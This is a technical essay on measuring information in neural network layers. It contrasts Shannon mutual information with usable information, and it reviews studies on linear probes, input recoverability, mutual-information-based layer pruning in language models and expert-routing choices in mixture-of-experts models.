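Suppose a layer encrypts its input X with a fixed key to produce R. Different inputs give different ciphertexts, so for a finite dataset I(X;R) equals H(X) and I(R;Y) equals I(X;Y), just as if the layer had copied its input. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of text encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the text from the ciphertext and the public key, but a practical language program would learn almost nothing about any label from the ciphertext.

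The encrypting layer's key must stay fixed for the ciphertext to keep all the information about the input. If the layer instead XORed each input with a new random key of the same length, the ciphertext would be independent of the input, and their mutual information would be zero. In practice, nobody without the key could tell this layer from the fixed-key one, even though only the fixed-key layer keeps the information.

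Estimates of mutual information also don't reliably show whether a layer contains information. If 10,000 images of ten equally common digits are all encrypted with the same key, the true mutual information I(R;Y) between the ciphertext R and the label Y is close to 3.3 bits, the full entropy of the label. The plug-in estimate is 3.3 bits because every ciphertext is different, but it would be the same if someone shuffled the labels. A neural critic scored on held-out images would give about zero because it cannot learn to decrypt them. A critic's estimate therefore depends on what the critic can extract, even though mutual information does not.

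### Usable information

Xu and colleagues make this dependence explicit. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, where each predictor f turns a response into probabilities for the label. The usable information is

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

Here H_V(Y|R) is the lowest average of −log f(Y|R) that predictors in V can reach, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without using R. Usable information, I_V, is the drop in prediction loss from using the layer. V must include predictors that ignore R, so the drop is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a number, with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, I_V is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

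A small example shows how I and I_V can differ. Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let the label be a. The parity of a and b is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| Layer | Units | I with the label (bits) | Linearly usable information (bits) | T (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The parity and b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The parity, b and their product | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

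In layer 2, neither unit is correlated with a, and the best linear classifier can only guess. Layer 3 adds the product of the parity and b, and a then equals the parity plus b minus twice the product. The product adds no information, since the other two units determine it, but it allows a linear classifier to read out the label.

When only linear classifiers are allowed, usable information can rise from layer 2 to layer 3, because a linear classifier on layer 3 amounts to a nonlinear classifier on layer 2. The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, which allows any classifier on layer 2, including one that first computes layer 3.

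Xu and colleagues also proved that samples give a reliable estimate of I_V if the family of predictors is simple enough. For linear predictors with bounded weights, their bound on the error shrinks as 1/√N and doesn't depend on the number of units. This is compatible with McAllester and Stratos's limit for large values of I, because Xu and colleagues assume log-probabilities between −B and B, which keeps I_V below 2B. But the bound on the error can be loose. With 10,000 samples and vectors of length at most 1, it allows an error of 0.38 nats at 98% confidence, when I_V cannot exceed 0.5 nats.

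### Linear probes and depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer of image networks that had already been trained. In ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth.

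By Fano's inequality, 69% accuracy on 1,000 equally common classes requires at least 6.0 bits of information about the class. Every earlier block and the image itself must therefore contain at least that much, although the probe at the input could read out almost none of it.

Some of the improvement may come from how Alain and Bengio kept the probes small. They averaged each channel over all positions, so the probe after the first block received 256 numbers and the one after the last block received 2,048. Usable information can also rise without learning. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

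Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed more clearly that information can become easier to read out without compression. Their ImageNet classifier, *i-RevNet*, is invertible up to its final projection onto the classes, so it discards no information about the image before that point. The classes still become easier to separate linearly with depth. A network can therefore generalize well on a hard task without compressing its input.

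A probe may also recover information that the network does not use. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) therefore compares linear probes in language models with the model's unembedding, the matrix that turns internal states into predictions of the next token. If a probe recovers more about the target token than the unembedding does, the layer contains information that has not yet fully reached the output.

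### Reconstructing a layer's input

Probes for labels measure one target at a time. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of a layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from its output. A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch of its input at a time, so for each layer they took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output for it. Recoverability is the share of variance (R²) that the decoder reconstructs on patches from 8,000 other images.

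The measurements covered nine networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and four trained on the smaller CIFAR datasets. In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, recoverability for filters wider than one pixel started near 1.0 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the final layer. In the other two, it ended at 0.66 (MobileNetV2) and 0.79 (EfficientNet-B0).

The compression a layer must apply to its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this compression by dividing the number of principal components that explain 98% of the patches' variance by the number of output channels. In four ResNet-50 layers of identical shape, this ratio was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively. Training had a smaller effect. Compared with random filters, trained filters changed average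 recoverability by between −0.10 and +0.04, and lowered it in 10 of the 13 networks.

These values are lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more wherever the layer was a real bottleneck. Neighbouring patches also overlap, so detail missing from one output position may be present in the next. Each value concerns the layer's own input, so it doesn't show how much of the original image remains.

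Recoverability has two practical advantages over an estimate of I. It is finite without added noise, and it works in wide layers. But it can rank layers differently, because it gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, while mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise. Take two correlated pixels whose rotated coordinates, sum and difference, have variances of 1.9 and 0.1:

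| What the encoder passes on | I (bits) | Recoverability (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| The sum, with noise of variance 0.01 | 3.79 | 0.945 |
| The sum, with noise of 0.19, and the difference, with noise of 0.001 | 5.06 | 0.913 |

Spiridonov and colleagues found such reversals when they modelled the patches of four ResNet-18 layers as Gaussian, which allows both quantities to be computed exactly. In three of the layers, trained filters transmitted less information than random ones (in one layer, 206 bits compared with 261), but in two of those three, the trained filters gave better reconstructions at low noise. On small binary patches, the rank correlation between retained information and recoverability was 0.97 for the best possible decoder and 0.85 for a linear one.

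### Removing layers from language models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MI-PRUN*, use mutual information to decide which blocks of a language model to delete. Each block adds its result to its input and passes on the sum. They estimate the mutual information between a block's input and output states and treat a high value as a sign that the block mostly repeats its input. A search then swaps candidate blocks in and out, scoring runs of neighbouring blocks together. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks, with ShortGPT, which ranks blocks by the cosine similarity of input and output, for comparison:

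| Model | Share removed (%) | Unpruned | MI-PRUN | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 15.3 | 65.9 | 63.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama2-13B | 24.4 | 70.6 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 13.1 | 74.5 | 65.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen-14B | 15.6 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 66.1 |

The method clearly works on three of the four models, although some of the lead may be luck. On one benchmark of ambiguous pronouns, the two pruned Llama2-7B models scored 63.46 and 36.54. These scores add up to 100, as they would if one model gave the same answer to every question and the other always gave the opposite answer. This benchmark accounts for 2.7 points of the 11.5-point gap between the two methods.

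The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that a block does least when its input completely determines its output, because mutual information is then at its maximum. But the input states of a text completely determine the output of every block. A block that decrypted its input would also have the maximum value, although it might do the most important work in the model. Zhang and colleagues don't name their estimator, and differences between blocks probably reflect its resolution. Their measure is best understood as the similarity between two states, and the benchmarks suggest that it is useful. The benchmarks don't show that it beats cosine similarity, because the two methods also search for blocks differently.

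*TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents TALE, a method for choosing which layers to delete from a model. TALE tries deleting each layer, keeps the deletion that gives the highest validation accuracy on one task, and repeats. Deleting only the third layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on hard school math problems from 39% to 59%. Deleting five layers raised its accuracy on easy science questions from 89.0% to 90.4%. In a separate test on easy science questions, using cosine similarity to choose two layers to delete lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 58.5%.

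TALE chooses which layers to delete without using mutual information. Naim and colleagues used it afterwards to look for an explanation. They estimated each layer's information about the correct answer with the neural critic MINE and with trained classifiers. The estimate dropped sharply at several layers, and deleting the layers TALE had chosen raised it at the next layer. But deleting every layer where the estimate dropped made the model perform very poorly.

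The true information in the states of the whole text cannot rise from one layer to the next, but the estimates rise and fall along the network. The estimates therefore measure how easily a classifier or critic can read the answer from the states it receives. A layer can make the answer harder to read while computing something that later layers need, which would explain why deleting all such layers does so much damage.

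### Choices among experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. These choices are discrete, so their mutual information is finite without added noise. In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recorded the router choices in gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text. This model picks 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. They computed plug-in estimates of each layer's entropy and of the mutual information between layers.

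There are 35,960 ways to pick 4 of 32 experts, so one layer's choice has an entropy of at most 15.1 bits. The estimated entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, or about 8.6 bits per layer. The set of possible choices is easily small enough to estimate a single layer's entropy from 100 million tokens, since the bias is only about 0.0003 bits.

For two layers together, there are about 1.3 billion possible pairs of choices, 13 times the number of tokens. If the choices were uniform and independent, their joint entropy would be 30.3 bits, but the plug-in estimate could not exceed 26.6. The estimated mutual information would then be at least 3.7 bits, even though the true value is zero. The real choices are far more concentrated. Two independent layers with 8.6 bits each would have a joint entropy of 17.2 bits, well below the 26.6-bit limit, so the bias is probably much smaller. Rare pairs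 could still inflate low values, and pairing one layer's choices with another layer's choices for unrelated tokens would measure this inflation.

Nuriyev and Kulp use the estimates mainly for qualitative comparison. The first seven layers share a lot of information with one another, while layers around the eleventh share less with both earlier and later layers. Counting matching expert numbers would be meaningless, but the estimates measure shared content because they don't change when the experts are renumbered.

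How much of the text someone can recover from the choices is a separate question. A small network given the choices for one token identified the token 63.1% of the time. A transformer given the choices for 32 consecutive tokens identified 91.2% of them, partly because it could also use the context.

### The case for mutual information

Usable information depends on the family of predictors, and the theory doesn't determine which family to use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, defend mutual information because it doesn't require this choice. The entropy of the label minus the average loss of any probe is a lower bound on I(R;Y). The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, so they see no reason to prefer simple probes. I(R;Y) also limits how much any probe or later layer can extract, however powerful.

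The language model BERT almost certainly produces different internal states for every sentence, so these states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues therefore measured how much more information about grammar BERT gives than a control that uses only the word itself. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it did so in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. They concluded that "ease of extraction" needs a formal definition, which usable information provides.

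The upper limit is helpful only when it is tight, as in a layer of two binary units. In a wide deterministic layer, I(R;Y) usually equals the information about Y in the input, so the limit is no tighter than the one the input already sets.

The data processing inequality can still correct a mistaken reading of a probe. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, studied models that generate human movement by removing noise step by step. At each step, the model computes an estimate of the finished motion from its last layer. Early in the process, a linear probe predicted the final balance of the body better from that layer than from the estimate, as if the model knew more than it showed. But the estimate is computed from the layer and the noisy input, so a better score from the layer may only mean that its information is easier to read. Ghorbani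 then tuned linear and nonlinear readouts equally carefully for both:

| Readout | R² from the layer | R² from the estimate | R² from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.84 | 0.72 | Not compared |
| Best tuned readout | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The layer's advantage disappeared, and adding the layer to the estimate did not improve it. This kind of comparison is called conditional probing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes an earlier use in language models, which showed that deeper layers add more to the word embeddings than separate probes had suggested. In Ghorbani's study, the one clear exception was the rate at which a jumping body falls. Early in the process, adding a layer raised R² for this rate by about 0.08, and the gain faded as the model's estimate improved.
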